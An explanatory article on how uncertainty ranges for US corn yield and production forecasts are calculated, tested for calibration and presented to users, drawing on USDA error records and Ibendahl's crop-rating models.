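# Uncertainty ranges for crop yield forecasts and how to present them to decision-makers

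## What a yield forecast range states and who relies on it

A crop yield forecast predicts, before harvest, how much of a crop each unit of land will produce. Governments, universities and private firms issue these forecasts through the growing season, usually as a single number called a point forecast. That number is nearly always somewhat wrong because the crop is still growing. A forecast range shows the likely size of the error by giving a lower value, an upper value and a probability that the final figure will fall between them.

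In its November 2025 *Crop Production* report, which Oklahoma Farm Report (2025) reprinted, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecast, for example, a US corn crop of 16.8 billion bushels at a yield of 186.0 bushels per acre. Readers can calculate a range from error statistics near the end of the report, though USDA did not print one beside the forecast. Its November corn forecasts of the past 20 years had a root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 1.3 percent. USDA used this to estimate a two-in-three chance that the forecast would be within 1.3 percent of the final estimate, and a nine-in-ten chance that it would be within 2.2 percent. DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Reports Summary* (2025) gave the more exact forecast of 16.752 billion bushels. The nine-in-ten range is 2.2 percent, or about 370 million bushels, either side of that figure, which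 is roughly 16.38 to 17.12 billion bushels.

If USDA kept issuing November forecasts under conditions like those of the past 20 years, about nine in ten of the final figures would be that close to the forecast. The ends of the range are not limits, since one outcome in ten should fall outside them. The range also depends on USDA's stated assumption that nothing is influencing this year's forecast that did not influence the recent ones.

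In January 2026 USDA put the crop at 17.021 billion bushels. The forecast had been 269 million bushels (1.6 percent) below this final figure, an error outside the two-in-three range but inside the nine-in-ten range. A single outcome can't show whether the stated chances are accurate.

### Yield, harvested area and production

Yield is production divided by harvested area, which is smaller than planted area because farmers cut some corn green for animal feed and abandon some fields. In *Acreage* (June 2026), USDA's National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) reported 95.3 million acres planted to corn and expected farmers to harvest 87.4 million of them for grain. This report is the usual starting point for area until August. Forecasters multiply expected yield by area to get production. *Crop Yield Forecasting* (2016), a survey of national systems by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization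 (FAO), warns that area figures for the current year are costly and rarely ready in time.

A production forecast therefore carries errors in both area and yield, and when both are small their percentages roughly add. The November 2025 yield forecast was very accurate, and most of the production miss came from area. Bond, Ramsey and Huang (2026), in *Feed Outlook*, reported that the January figures raised harvested area by 1.2 million acres and yield by only half a bushel per acre. The extra acres, at 186 bushels each, account for about 223 million bushels of the miss, and the higher yield for about 46 million.

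Forecasts of yield and harvested area can also move in opposite directions. Johnson (2025), in *September 2025 Grain Market Report*, noted that USDA cut its yield forecast by 2.1 bushels per acre that month but raised its production forecast by 72 million bushels, because it had added 1.3 million harvested acres. Much the same happened in August 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *USDA Reports Largest-Ever Combined Corn & Soy Planted Acreage*.

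Some production ranges leave out error in the acreage estimate. On 1 July 2026, in *A Good Corn Crop, Just a Smaller One*, Kansas State University economist Gregg Ibendahl (2026) used USDA's weekly crop condition ratings to forecast a corn yield of 178.7 to 187.9 bushels per acre and production of 15,625 to 16,428 million bushels. The production range is the yield range multiplied by a fixed 87.434 million acres. In August USDA raised the acreage, and the model's production estimate rose by 195 million bushels although no state's yield forecast had changed. That increase is nearly half the distance from the middle of the July production range to either end. USDA's percentages include acreage error because USDA computes them from past errors in its production forecasts.

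### Forecasting a harvest and estimating one

A forecast is made while the crop's yield can still change, whereas an estimate describes a crop that has already grown, so its only uncertainty comes from not having measured the whole crop.

Li, Irgau and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation*, worked on an estimate of this kind for crop insurers in Africa. Area-based insurance depends on the average yield of a whole zone. Insurers find that average through crop cuts: staff harvest and weigh sample plots in randomly chosen fields. This is slow work, so Li and colleagues tested how much photographs of further fields could add. Their data covered nearly 20,000 rice and maize fields in Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe, each with photos and two crop cuts, and they trained an image model to predict the yield from the photo. They then estimated the zone's average as

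$$\hat\theta = \bar Y - \lambda\,(\bar f_{cut} - \bar f_{photo})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average of the crop cuts, $\bar f_{cut}$ is the average predicted yield in the fields with crop cuts, and $\bar f_{photo}$ is the same average in fields with photos only. The predictions also account for each field's location. If the average predicted yield is higher in the fields with crop cuts than in the others, the correction lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely predictions follow measured yields, so a useless image model gets a weight near zero and does little harm.

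Adding the photos was as useful as taking 73 percent more crop cuts for rice and 12 to 23 percent more for maize. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the zone average contained the true average in 91.6 to 95.2 percent of trials. However, Li and colleagues had no fields with only photos, so they simulated them by drawing repeatedly from the same records. The rice result also rests on only 29 zones. The paper's large-sample formula gives a gain of about 19 percent for rice, based on the image model's average fit within zones (an R-squared of 0.20), so the maize figures look like the safer guide.

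With enough crop cuts a confidence interval of this sort shrinks to almost nothing. A predictive interval, meant to contain the yield of one coming season, cannot. The annual US corn yields for 1996 to 2025, from a January briefing by USDA NASS (2026), show the difference. A straight line through those 30 yields rises by 1.9 bushels a year and gives a trend yield, the yield to expect in a normal season, of 185.0 bushels for 2026. Single seasons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 9.0 bushels, while the height of the line in 2026 has a standard error of about 3.4. With the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, the two 90 percent ranges are:

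- confidence interval for the trend yield: 185.0 ± 1.70 × 3.4, or about 179 to 191
- predictive interval for the 2026 harvest: 185.0 ± 1.70 × √(9.0² + 3.4²), or about 169 to 201

The second range is almost three times as wide. A much longer record would shrink the 3.4 towards zero but leave the 9.0 unchanged, because 2026's weather is a single season, not an average of many.

Forecasters do not keep the terms "confidence interval" and "predictive interval" separate. USDA labels the column containing its 2.2 percent figure "90 percent confidence interval", though the figure describes a predictive interval. Ibendahl also calls the model's bounds a confidence interval. If that term is accurate, the range describes the average yield for a given set of ratings and is too narrow for a single harvest.

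### Where the error comes from

Most of the error in a May forecast comes from weather that has not happened yet. USDA's first projection for the 2026 corn yield was 183 bushels per acre, which assumed normal planting progress and normal summer weather, according to AgriNews (2026). The Midwest then had a stressful July, and by November USDA had lowered its projection to 179.6 bushels per acre, with a crop of 15.893 billion bushels, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). That reduction was small by past standards. In *Understanding and Evaluating WAOB/USDA Corn Yield Forecasts*, Irwin, Good and Sanders (2015) found that the May projections from 1993 to 2014 missed the final yield by 6.0 percent on average, and that the worst was almost 33 percent too high. By July the average miss was still 5.0 percent.

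USDA starts surveying farmers in August, and its forecast error falls faster from then on. *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield* (Ibendahl, 2026) put the standard deviation of that error over the 1996 to 2025 seasons at 5.3 bushels per acre in August, 4.5 in September and 3.0 in October.

Model error is the chance that a relation that held in past seasons fails in this one. Ibendahl's model had followed Tennessee's yields closely (an R-squared of 0.90), yet in August 2026 it predicted 187.8 bushels there, while USDA's survey gave 163.0. National forecasts that month differed by almost ten bushels. The model predicted 183.0 just before the USDA report, USDA forecast 180.7, and Pro Farmer, a private forecaster that sends scouts through thousands of fields, forecast 173.2 later in the month. This kind of error shrinks as forecasters replace indirect signs with direct measurements.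 From September, NASS staff count plants and ears in sample plots, and at maturity they weigh the grain.

The input data also add error, because each survey covers only a sample of producers. USDA interviewed about 6,690 producers for the November 2025 forecast and drew on about 73,000 for the January estimate.

Area error also shrinks, but on a different schedule from yield error, so its share of the production error changes. Suppose that in August the typical error is 3 percent for yield and 1 percent for area, and the two errors are independent. The typical production error is then √(3² + 1²), or 3.2 percent, and area error adds little to it. If by November the yield error has fallen to 0.8 percent and the area error is still 1 percent, the production error is 1.3 percent and area contributes more to it than yield does.

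Some uncertainty about the yield remains after harvest. USDA calls its January figure final, but Irwin and colleagues point out that the agency sometimes revises it a year or more later, notably after the farm census it takes every five years. A forecast's measured error therefore depends a little on which "final" figure it is compared with.

### Coverage, width and calibration

The nominal level of a range is the probability attached to it. Empirical coverage is the share of past outcomes that fell inside the ranges issued for them, and a forecaster is well calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level. The width of a range is the distance between its ends.

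A hypothetical example shows why coverage alone is a poor test. Suppose three forecasters each issued a "90 percent" range for the US corn yield in each of the ten seasons from 2016 to 2025. Forecaster A always gave 100 to 250 bushels per acre. Forecaster B gave the previous year's yield plus or minus 8 bushels, and forecaster C gave it plus or minus 5.

| Season | Final yield | A: 100 to 250 | B: last year ± 8 | C: last year ± 5 |
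|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 174.6 | inside | inside | outside |
| 2017 | 176.6 | inside | inside | inside |
| 2018 | 176.4 | inside | inside | inside |
| 2019 | 167.5 | inside | outside | outside |
| 2020 | 171.4 | inside | inside | inside |
| 2021 | 176.7 | inside | inside | outside |
| 2022 | 173.4 | inside | inside | inside |
| 2023 | 177.3 | inside | inside | inside |
| 2024 | 179.3 | inside | inside | inside |
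| 2025 | 186.5 | inside | inside | outside |
| **Coverage** | | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Width** | | 150 | 16 | 10 |

A was never wrong and told nobody anything, because every yield since 1996 lies between 100 and 250. C's ranges are the narrowest, but a reader who took the 90 percent at face value would have had four surprises in ten years instead of one. B is the most useful of the three: its coverage matches its nominal level at about a tenth of A's width. (The 8 bushels were chosen with hindsight, which is cheating, and ten seasons are in any case too few to establish that a range really holds 90 percent of the time.)

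### Who issues forecasts and who uses them

At USDA, the World Agricultural Outlook Board projects corn yield from the trend in May, June and July, and NASS forecasts it using surveys from August to November. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the MARS crop forecasting system and publishes bulletins from it. Many countries have their own systems; FAO describes those of Belgium, China, Morocco and South Africa, and mentions an Indian centre that forecasts eight major crops. University teams, such as Ibendahl's and a group led from the University of Nebraska, usually work from models. The Nebraska-led group forecasts corn at 43 locations, according to CropWatch's *2026 Corn Yield Forecasts*.

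Users listed in USDA NASS's *USDA unlocks the power of producer insights* (2026) include farmers, grain handlers, lenders, crop insurers and policymakers. Farmers have to decide whether to sell grain before harvest or store it. Traders decide whether to buy or sell futures, often within minutes of a release. Corn futures extended their gains after the August 2026 forecast, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US farmers to harvest second largest corn crop ever despite lower yields* (2026). Exporters decide how much grain to promise to buyers abroad, and insurers decide how much money to hold against claims. A ministry may have to decide whether to arrange imports, and an aid agency where to send food before a poor harvest comes in. FAO observes that users care mostly about abnormal years, which are also when statistical models are least certain. The low end of a range therefore matters more than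 its middle for many of these decisions.

Forecasters state the uncertainty to these readers in four main ways. The first is to publish one number with the record of past errors, as USDA does. The second is to take a range directly from a model. Ibendahl uses a regression, and others use Bayesian models (which combine prior knowledge with data), simulations of plant growth or machine learning. The third is to widen or narrow the range from any such model according to how far the model missed in past seasons. The fourth is to give a chance or a category instead of a range. Ibendahl also did this in August 2026, putting the chance that the US corn yield would finish below trend at 65 percent, and agencies that warn of food shortages sort whole regions into classes of severity.

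## The case for publishing one number with its record of past errors

USDA used to give farm price forecasts as ranges, but it publishes yield and production forecasts as single numbers and leaves readers to work out a range from its past errors.

### How USDA arrives at the number

USDA does not ask farmers about corn yields until late July. Its May, June and July projections are "weather-adjusted trend yields" (Maples, 2026, *USDA Revises Crop Acres and Yields in August WASDE*). For the August forecast, NASS asks farmers what they expect to harvest. It interviewed about 14,900 farmers in 2025 (NASS, *Crop Production*, August 2025) and still describes farmers' answers as the foundation of its August forecasts (NASS, 2026).

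Field counts start in September. The September edition of NASS's *Crop Production* (2025) describes the procedure. In the states that grow about 75 percent of the crop, field staff place two sample plots at random in each selected field, count the plants and take other measurements that help predict the number and weight of the ears. They return every month until the corn is mature, then harvest the plots and weigh the grain. After the farmer harvests the rest of the field, they sample another plot to measure the grain the combine left behind. In September 2025, NASS sampled 3,090 plots or fields, interviewed 7,600 farmers and used satellite images of the Corn Belt, according to Prillaman (2025), in *September Crop Production*.

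NASS uses data from past seasons to convert its September field counts into bushels. One method averages the counts across a state and applies the relation between such averages and state yields over 15 years, according to farmdoc daily (2014), a University of Illinois publication. Yields calculated from field counts have tended to be too high. NASS measures that tendency and corrects for it, so past errors already help set the forecast.

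The Agricultural Statistics Board, a panel within NASS, then compares the surveys with earlier years, the weather and the analyses of regional offices, and decides on a forecast. Because people make this judgment, NASS can't calculate its margin of error with a formula, but it can check how far off the Board's forecasts were in earlier years.

### From past errors to a stated chance

NASS does this separately for each month's forecast:

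1. For each of the last 20 seasons, take the forecast minus the final estimate and divide by the final estimate. The August 2025 forecast was 16,742 million bushels and the final estimate 17,021 million, so that season's error is −1.6 percent.
2. Square the 20 percentages, average them and take the square root. This is the RMSE.
3. State a two-in-three chance that the new forecast will be within one RMSE of the final estimate.
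4. Multiply the RMSE by about 1.73 and state a nine-in-ten chance for the wider range.

With $F_i$ for the forecast and $A_i$ for the final estimate in season $i$, the calculation is

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\left(\frac{F_i-A_i}{A_i}\right)^2},\qquad \text{nine-in-ten range}\approx \pm\,1.73\times\text{RMSE}$$

In September 2025, the corn forecast was 16.814 billion bushels, with a root mean square error (RMSE) of 2.8 percent and a 90 percent range of plus or minus 4.9 percent. That range ran from 15.99 to 17.64 billion bushels, and the final figure fell within it.

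NASS explains the RMSE in words but gives no formula for the multiplier. The multiplier almost certainly comes from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use in place of the normal curve when they have estimated the spread from few observations. Only a multiplier between 1.726 and 1.732 fits every crop in the August and September 2025 tables, though the rounded corn figures alone are too imprecise to show this (4.9 divided by 2.8 is 1.75). Student's t gives 1.729 for a sample of 20, while the normal curve gives 1.645. This is an inference from the tables, but if it is right, the nine-in-ten statement also depends on the errors being roughly bell-shaped.

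### Twenty years or forty-five

USDA publishes a second reliability table in its monthly *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates*, or WASDE. The two tables describe the same kind of forecast, but the WASDE one uses 45 years of errors. For August corn production, USDA's *WASDE* (2026) gave an RMSE of 6.2 percent and a nine-in-ten range of 10.5 percent. The 20-year figures in NASS's August 2025 report were 3.8 and 6.5 percent. (The August 2026 edition drops the oldest season and adds 2025, so its figures may differ a little.) Applied to the August 2026 forecast of 16,013 million bushels, the two records give very different ranges:

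| Record | RMSE | Nine-in-ten range | Production, billion bushels | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.8% | ± 6.5% | 14.97 to 17.05 | 2.08 |
| 45 years | 6.2% | ± 10.5% | 14.33 to 17.69 | 3.36 |

The difference between the 20-year and 45-year ranges matters to anyone planning for a poor harvest. In August, USDA expected 1,653 million bushels of corn to be left over at the end of the marketing year. If use stayed the same, a crop at the low end of the 20-year range would leave about 610 million bushels, and one at the low end of the 45-year range would leave none.

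Oddly, the average miss in bushels is almost identical in the two records: 370 million over 20 years and 373 million over 45. Crops were much smaller in the 1980s, so a miss of that size was a larger percentage of them. Taking the recent seasons out of the 45-year record leaves an RMSE of about 7.7 percent for the 24 older ones, twice the recent figure. (This is approximate. The largest miss is 1,192 million bushels in the 20-year table but only 1,096 million in the longer one, so the two tables must use different "final" figures for at least one season, probably because USDA later revised it.)

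Weather risk also seems to have been greater in the older seasons, at least in percentage terms. US corn yields differed from trend by more than 7.5 percent in 20 of the 30 years from 1965 to 1994, but in only three of the next 30, according to *National corn yields and deviation from trendline over time*. The 20-year record therefore looks like the better guide to an ordinary season for a forecast made in 2026. But the longer record contains more bad summers, so a trader or ministry worried about one may reasonably prefer it.

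### A yield range for the 2026 crop

Both tables cover production, so neither gives a range for yield. A yield range can be calculated from the standard deviation of August yield errors, which Ibendahl found to be 5.3 bushels per acre. For 30 seasons the Student's t multiplier is 1.70, so the nine-in-ten range is the forecast plus or minus 9.0 bushels per acre. For the August 2026 forecast of 180.7, that range is 171.7 to 189.7 bushels per acre. The two-in-three range is about 175.4 to 186.0.

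Here is how the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026, with yield in bushels per acre and production in millions of bushels:

| Report | 2025 yield | 2025 production | 2026 yield | 2026 production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 188.8 | 16,742 | 180.7 | 16,013 |
| September | 186.7 | 16,814 | 178.5 | 15,800 |
| October | no report | no report | about 181 | 16,034 |
| November | 186.0 | 16,752 | 179.6 | 15,893 |
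| January (final) | 186.5 | 17,021 | due in 2027 | due in 2027 |

The September 2026 figures are the ones USDA first published, as reported in Little Apple Post's *USDA lowers 2026 corn production outlook, raises soybean estimate* (2026). The October production figure is the November figure plus the 141-million-bushel November cut reported in EconoTimes' *USDA Cuts Corn Crop and Stock Forecasts as Grain Futures Rise* (2026). Dividing October production by the 88.5 million harvested acres implied by the September and November figures gives a yield of about 181 bushels per acre.

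In November, the 2026 yield forecast was 1.1 bushels per acre lower than in August, a small change given the August range of plus or minus 9 bushels. The final yield could still differ. But if the November production forecast is off by no more than 2.2 percent, the limit of its nine-in-ten range (using the 2025 figure), production will end between 15.54 and 16.24 billion bushels, well inside both August ranges.

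The 2025 errors were more complicated. In July USDA forecast production of 15,705 million bushels, which was 7.7 percent too low. In August it raised the forecast by 1,037 million, according to its August briefing (USDA, 2025). The August yield forecast was 2.3 bushels too high, which alone would have made the production forecast about 210 million bushels too high. But USDA had also counted about 2.6 million harvested acres too few, which lowered the forecast by roughly 490 million bushels. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving the production forecast 279 million bushels too low. In September USDA added about half of the missing acres. The November production forecast was still almost as far off as August's, because the yield forecast was by then nearly right and no longer offset the remaining acreage error. There was no October forecast to compare because a government shutdown had stopped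 the report (Syngenta, *US Corn Yield Cut Modest; Ending Stocks Creep Higher*, 2025).

### What a record of errors covers

A forecaster who estimates uncertainty from past errors does not need to list what can go wrong, because those errors already include the combined effects of bad weather, unrepresentative samples, farmers' pessimism, acreage mistakes and poor judgment by the Board.

The record of past errors also includes mistakes in the reports themselves, which no statistical model of corn growth allows for. On 23 October 2026, NASS announced corrections to its September *Crop Production* report after people had raised concerns about the gap between its September and October corn estimates, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Crop Report Revisions Highlight Importance of Accurate Estimates* (2026). The record will include this mistake if NASS enters the September figure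 it first published, which readers had acted on for six weeks, rather than the corrected one.

Ranges from models are often much narrower than ranges based on past errors, which is part of the case for publishing the past errors. Just before the August 2026 report, Ibendahl's crop-condition model gave a range of 179.1 to 186.8 bushels per acre, less than half as wide as the range based on the past errors of USDA's August forecasts. Pro Farmer's forecast later that month, 173.2, was well below the model's range but inside the wider one. Nobody yet knows which forecast was closest. Still, when two careful forecasters disagree by more than seven bushels in the same month, a range of about four bushels either side looks too narrow.

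The method is also easy to check. Anyone with 20 old forecasts and the matching final figures can repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet and see whether the agency got it right. A ministry can do the same calculation even if its forecasts come from a committee or from a model that none of its staff fully understands, as long as it has kept its old forecasts.

### Every season gets the same percentage

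The method uses the same percentages every August, whatever the growing conditions. They may be right on average, but they cannot be right for every season. In 2012, a severe drought had done its damage before the August survey, and Ibendahl found that USDA's August forecast came within 0.3 bushels of the final yield. A range of nine bushels either side was far too wide that year. The same range might be too narrow in a season with late planting and a dry spell just beginning.

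A defender can fairly answer that the percentage is only meant to be right over many seasons. The defender may add that hardly anyone can tell in August which seasons will bring the large misses, but this is doubtful, because in 2012 the damage was visible from the road. A better argument is that 20 or 30 seasons contain too few droughts to show how much narrower the range should be in a drought year. A forecaster who wants the range's width to vary by season needs a model, and has to trust it.

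### Old errors come from old methods

USDA's assumption that this year's forecast resembles recent ones is weakest where the agency has changed its methods. In 2014 the August corn forecast used field counts as well as farmers' reports, according to farmdoc daily, but the counts now begin in September. The acreage estimates have changed too. Farmers in several federal programs must report their plantings to USDA's Farm Service Agency. August 2025 was only the second time that NASS used those reports so early in the season, according to a post by USDA's chief economist Seth Meyer, quoted by eFeedLink (2025). NASS relied on them more heavily in 2026. Most of the August errors in the 20-year record therefore come from forecasts that NASS made with different methods.

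These changes do not seem to have made the corn forecasts worse. Ibendahl found that the average August miss fell from 5.1 bushels per acre in the first part of the 30-year record to 3.0 from 2012 on. Farmdoc daily (2011) also found that August corn forecasts had become more accurate, though soybean forecasts had become slightly less so. If the errors since 2012 are normally distributed, an average miss of 3.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8, and the nine-in-ten range for August 2026 narrows from 171.7–189.7 to about 174–187.

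Using only recent years would give each season more weight. A single miss of 1,192 million bushels, on a crop of, say, 14 billion, is 8.5 percent, and its square makes up about a quarter of the 20-year total of squared errors. In a ten-year record it could make up half. The range would widen when such a season entered the record and narrow when it left, even if forecasters were no better or worse. Publishing the individual errors as well as their RMSE would let readers choose which years to use.

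### Whether the errors lean one way

A symmetric range makes sense only if forecasts are about as likely to be too high as too low. In the 20 years to 2024, the August corn production forecast was above the final figure 13 times and below it seven times. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in four. Over 45 years the forecast was low 26 times and high 19 times, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven even more often. For yield, Ibendahl found no statistically meaningful bias in the August, September or October forecasts.

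Removing the recent seasons from the 45-year count leaves about 18 low forecasts and six high ones. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 40, so USDA may have tended to forecast low before 2005 and then stopped, or even started to forecast high. The comparison is rough, and the dividing line was chosen after the fact. But it is a reason not to adjust a 2026 forecast up or down because of old errors, and NASS itself warns readers not to infer a direction for the current year from its counts.

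According to farmdoc daily, the economists Isengildina, Irwin and Good found very little evidence that USDA's later corn or soybean revisions followed from an August forecast that was large compared with trend. Grain traders have a saying that "big crops get bigger", meaning that USDA raises a large forecast further as harvest approaches. Seasons that ended with large crops seem to confirm this, partly because choosing seasons by their final size tends to pick those in which the early forecast was too low. The economists instead chose seasons by the size of the August forecast, which is all that a trader can know at the time.

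### Errors that last from month to month

An error in the August yield forecast usually persists into September. In Ibendahl's figures, an average of about 77 percent of the August error remained in September and about 40 percent in October. The correlation between errors in consecutive months was 0.86 to 0.91.

This looks like evidence of smoothing. A forecaster who smooths adjusts the forecast by less than new evidence warrants, perhaps to avoid having to reverse the change later. As a result, one cut tends to follow another. If USDA did this, its September range would be centered on the wrong number, and readers could improve the forecast by moving it a little further in the direction of the last revision.

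Most of the persistence would occur without smoothing, though, because neither the August nor the September forecaster knows September's weather, and both forecasts will miss its effects. If the forecaster makes full use of the evidence each month, the share of August's error that should remain in September is the ratio of the two error variances, (4.5/5.3)², or 72 percent. For October it is (3.0/5.3)², or 32 percent. The actual shares of 77 and 40 percent are a little higher, as mild smoothing would produce, but with 30 seasons each gap is about one standard error or less. The 2026 forecasts also do little to show whether forecasters smooth, because the production forecast fell in September, rose in October and fell again in November, and one of those figures needed correcting.

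Forecast errors can persist from month to month for innocent reasons, so a season in which the final yield falls outside the August, September and October ranges is closer to one failure than to three. Counting by season rather than by monthly report therefore gives a better measure of how often USDA's ranges contain the final yield.

### Ranges that include impossible values

The clearest failure in the reliability tables is in soybean ending stocks, the soybeans left over at the end of the marketing year. The August 2026 WASDE put US stocks at 320 million bushels, with a 90 percent range of plus or minus 114.7 percent. Taken literally, that range runs from minus 47 million to 687 million bushels.

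Stocks are hard to forecast because they are a small difference between two large numbers. USDA expected a total supply of 4,869 million bushels and use of 4,549 million, which would leave 320 million in stocks. An error of 1 percent in the size of the crop is about 45 million bushels, or 14 percent of those stocks. Percentage errors also become very large in years when stocks end up very low, since a moderate miss is then larger than the final figure. Over the 45 years the average miss was 2.9 million metric tons, or about 107 million bushels. That is about a third of the current forecast, far less than 115 percent.

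Part of the absurdity comes from how readers apply the percentage. NASS measures errors as a percentage of the final estimate, but the final estimate is not known yet, so readers take the percentage of the forecast. For small errors this hardly matters. For large ones it does. If a forecast $F$ will be within a fraction $p$ of the final figure, the final figure lies between

$$\frac{F}{1+p}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{F}{1-p}$$

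as long as $p$ is less than 1. Assuming that WASDE calculates its percentages in the same way, the 45-year range for the August 2026 corn crop becomes 14.49 to 17.89 billion bushels instead of 14.33 to 17.69, a small shift upward. For soybean stocks $p$ is greater than 1, so the lower end becomes 149 million bushels and there is no upper end at all. That is at least possible, but a storage company could not do much with it.

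A better fix is to record each past error as a ratio, the final figure divided by the forecast, and to calculate the range from the logarithms of those ratios. The range then cannot go below zero, and it extends further upward than downward, which suits a quantity that can double but cannot fall by more than 100 percent. This method still requires only old forecasts and final figures.

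## The case for ranges from statistical, Bayesian and crop-simulation models

People who favor model-based ranges want the width to change with the season. They want it to be narrow in a year like 2012, when the damage was plain by August, and wide when much can still change or when conditions fall outside the record. Unlike a table of past errors, a model can do this because it uses this season's crop ratings, temperatures or soil moisture.

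### A regression on crop ratings

The simplest such model combines the trend yield with the weekly crop ratings, in which NASS reports the share of each state's crop in excellent, good, fair, poor and very poor condition. *Estimates of Corn Production and Yields Based on 6/30/2024 Crop Conditions* (Ibendahl, 2024) turns the five shares into an index from 0 to 100. Each percent of the crop counts 1 if excellent, 0.75 if good, 0.5 if fair, 0.25 if poor and 0 if very poor. A crop that is 15 percent excellent, 45 percent good, 25 percent fair, 10 percent poor and 5 percent very poor scores about 64.

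For each state and week, Ibendahl uses the past 30 years of data to fit a line relating that week's index to how far the final yield was above or below trend. Applying the line to this year's index gives the forecast. Because each week has its own fit, late-June ratings are weighted by how well late-June ratings predicted yield in the past.

The textbook predictive interval for a regression of this kind is

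$$\hat y \;\pm\; t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the forecast, $n$ the number of past seasons and $s$ the typical distance of those seasons from the fitted line. The Student's t multiplier, $t$, is 1.70 for a 90 percent range with 30 past seasons. This year's index is $x_0$, and $\bar x$ is the average of the past indexes $x_i$.

Each term under the square root represents a different source of error. The 1 represents the coming season's scatter around the line. Without it, the formula gives a confidence interval for the average yield at that rating. The $1/n$ represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. Because the fitted line always passes through the average of the past data, a slightly wrong slope adds little error when the index is near average and more as the index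 moves away from it.

This widening is small even in a very bad year. Suppose the 30 past indexes average 68 with a standard deviation of 7, and the range in an average season is 10 bushels either side of the forecast. If the index drops to 50 in such a year, the range grows to about 11 bushels either side. The formula assumes that the line stays straight and that yields scatter around it equally at every index value. If yields are harder to predict in a drought, the forecaster has to build that into the model separately.

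The quality of the fit matters far more. With an R-squared of 0.90, the scatter around the fit is √(1 − 0.90), or 32 percent, of the original scatter. With an R-squared of 0.33, which Ibendahl reported for Kansas corn in July 2026, it is 82 percent. In an April forecast for Kansas wheat with an R-squared of 0.32, Ibendahl gave 36.2 bushels per acre and a range of 31.1 to 41.4, or 14 percent either side.

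### What the August 2026 range covers

Just before USDA's August 2026 report, Ibendahl's model forecast a national corn yield of 183.0 bushels per acre, with a range of 179.1 to 186.8. The article calls this range a confidence interval but does not give its confidence level, so readers cannot tell how often yields should fall outside it.

If this were a 90 percent range, the standard deviation of the forecast error would be about 2.3 bushels. For USDA's August survey forecasts it is 5.3, or perhaps 3.8 since 2012, and forecasts based on crop ratings alone are unlikely to be that much more accurate. If this were a two-in-three range, the standard deviation would be about 3.9, which is at least believable.

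Ibendahl's 65 percent chance of a below-trend yield also gives some evidence of how many outcomes the published range would contain, but the evidence is weak because changing the trend by one bushel changes the result greatly. With a trend yield of 185.0, that chance implies a standard deviation of about 5.2, and the range would contain only 54 percent of outcomes. With a trend of 184.0, it would contain 86 percent.

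The 2024 article gives a stronger reason to think the ranges are too narrow. Ibendahl wrote that in late June the model was "basically giving a trend line estimate", but its national range was 174.8 to 184.6 bushels, or 4.9 bushels either side of its midpoint. Yields in single seasons vary around the national trend with a standard deviation of about 9 bushels, so a 90 percent range based on the trend alone would be about 16 bushels either side.

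The later yields have mostly fallen inside the ranges, but not by much:

| Forecast date | Forecast | Range | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2024 | 179.7 | 174.8 to 184.6 | 179.3 (inside) |
| September 2024 | 183.1 | 179.5 to 186.8 | 179.3 (just outside) |
| September 2025 | 188.2 | 184.3 to 192.0 | 186.5 (inside) |
| August 2026 | 183.0 | 179.1 to 186.8 | 179.6 (inside, not final) |

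The September 2024 figures come from AgManager.info (2024). *Estimates of Corn Production and Yields Based on 9/2/25 Crop Conditions* (Ibendahl, 2025) provides the September 2025 figures. The last yield is USDA's November forecast, as reported by DTN Progressive Farmer. In 2024 the model's June forecast was nearly right, but the forecast then moved away from the actual yield while its range narrowed. All four forecasts were too high, but they cover only three seasons, one of which is unfinished.

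Forecasts for single states have been much further off. In Tennessee, the model's forecast was 24.8 bushels above USDA's, despite an R-squared of 0.90. The model gave only a 4 percent chance of a yield below trend. Ibendahl put the Tennessee forecast 10 to 15 bushels above trend, so a 4 percent chance implies a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 9 bushels. That makes the 24.8-bushel gap about three to four standard deviations. USDA's figure is also a forecast and may prove too low, but a gap that large should almost never happen if the model's stated uncertainty is right.

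A high R-squared means that ratings and yields moved together in past seasons, but it doesn't establish that the people rating Tennessee's fields in 2026 judged them as they did before, or that they could see the damage the season did to the crop. *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Soybean Yield* (Ibendahl, 2026) reports that the model for Louisiana soybeans also had a high R-squared, 0.86, yet its estimate was 9.4 bushels above USDA's 47.0.

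### From state ranges to a national one

Ibendahl forecasts 18 states separately, adds up their production, scales the total to the whole country and divides by harvested area. The forecasts can simply be added, but the width of the combined range depends on whether the states' errors cancel.

For $n$ equally important states, each with an error standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two states' errors, the standard deviation of the national error is

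$$\sigma_{nat}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If forecast errors in 18 states each have a standard deviation of 10 bushels and are independent, the error in the national average has a standard deviation of about 2.4 bushels. With a correlation of 0.5 between states, it is 7.3 bushels, about three times as much. Adding more states would barely reduce this, because at that correlation it cannot fall below 7.1. A forecaster who builds a national range by averaging the low ends of the state ranges, and then the high ends, is assuming a correlation of 1.

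Corn production is concentrated in a few states, which further weakens the cancelling of errors. Illinois and Iowa together grow about 31 percent of the crop, and the top five states grow about 60 percent. With those shares, even independent state errors would give a national error of about 3.0 bushels instead of 2.4.

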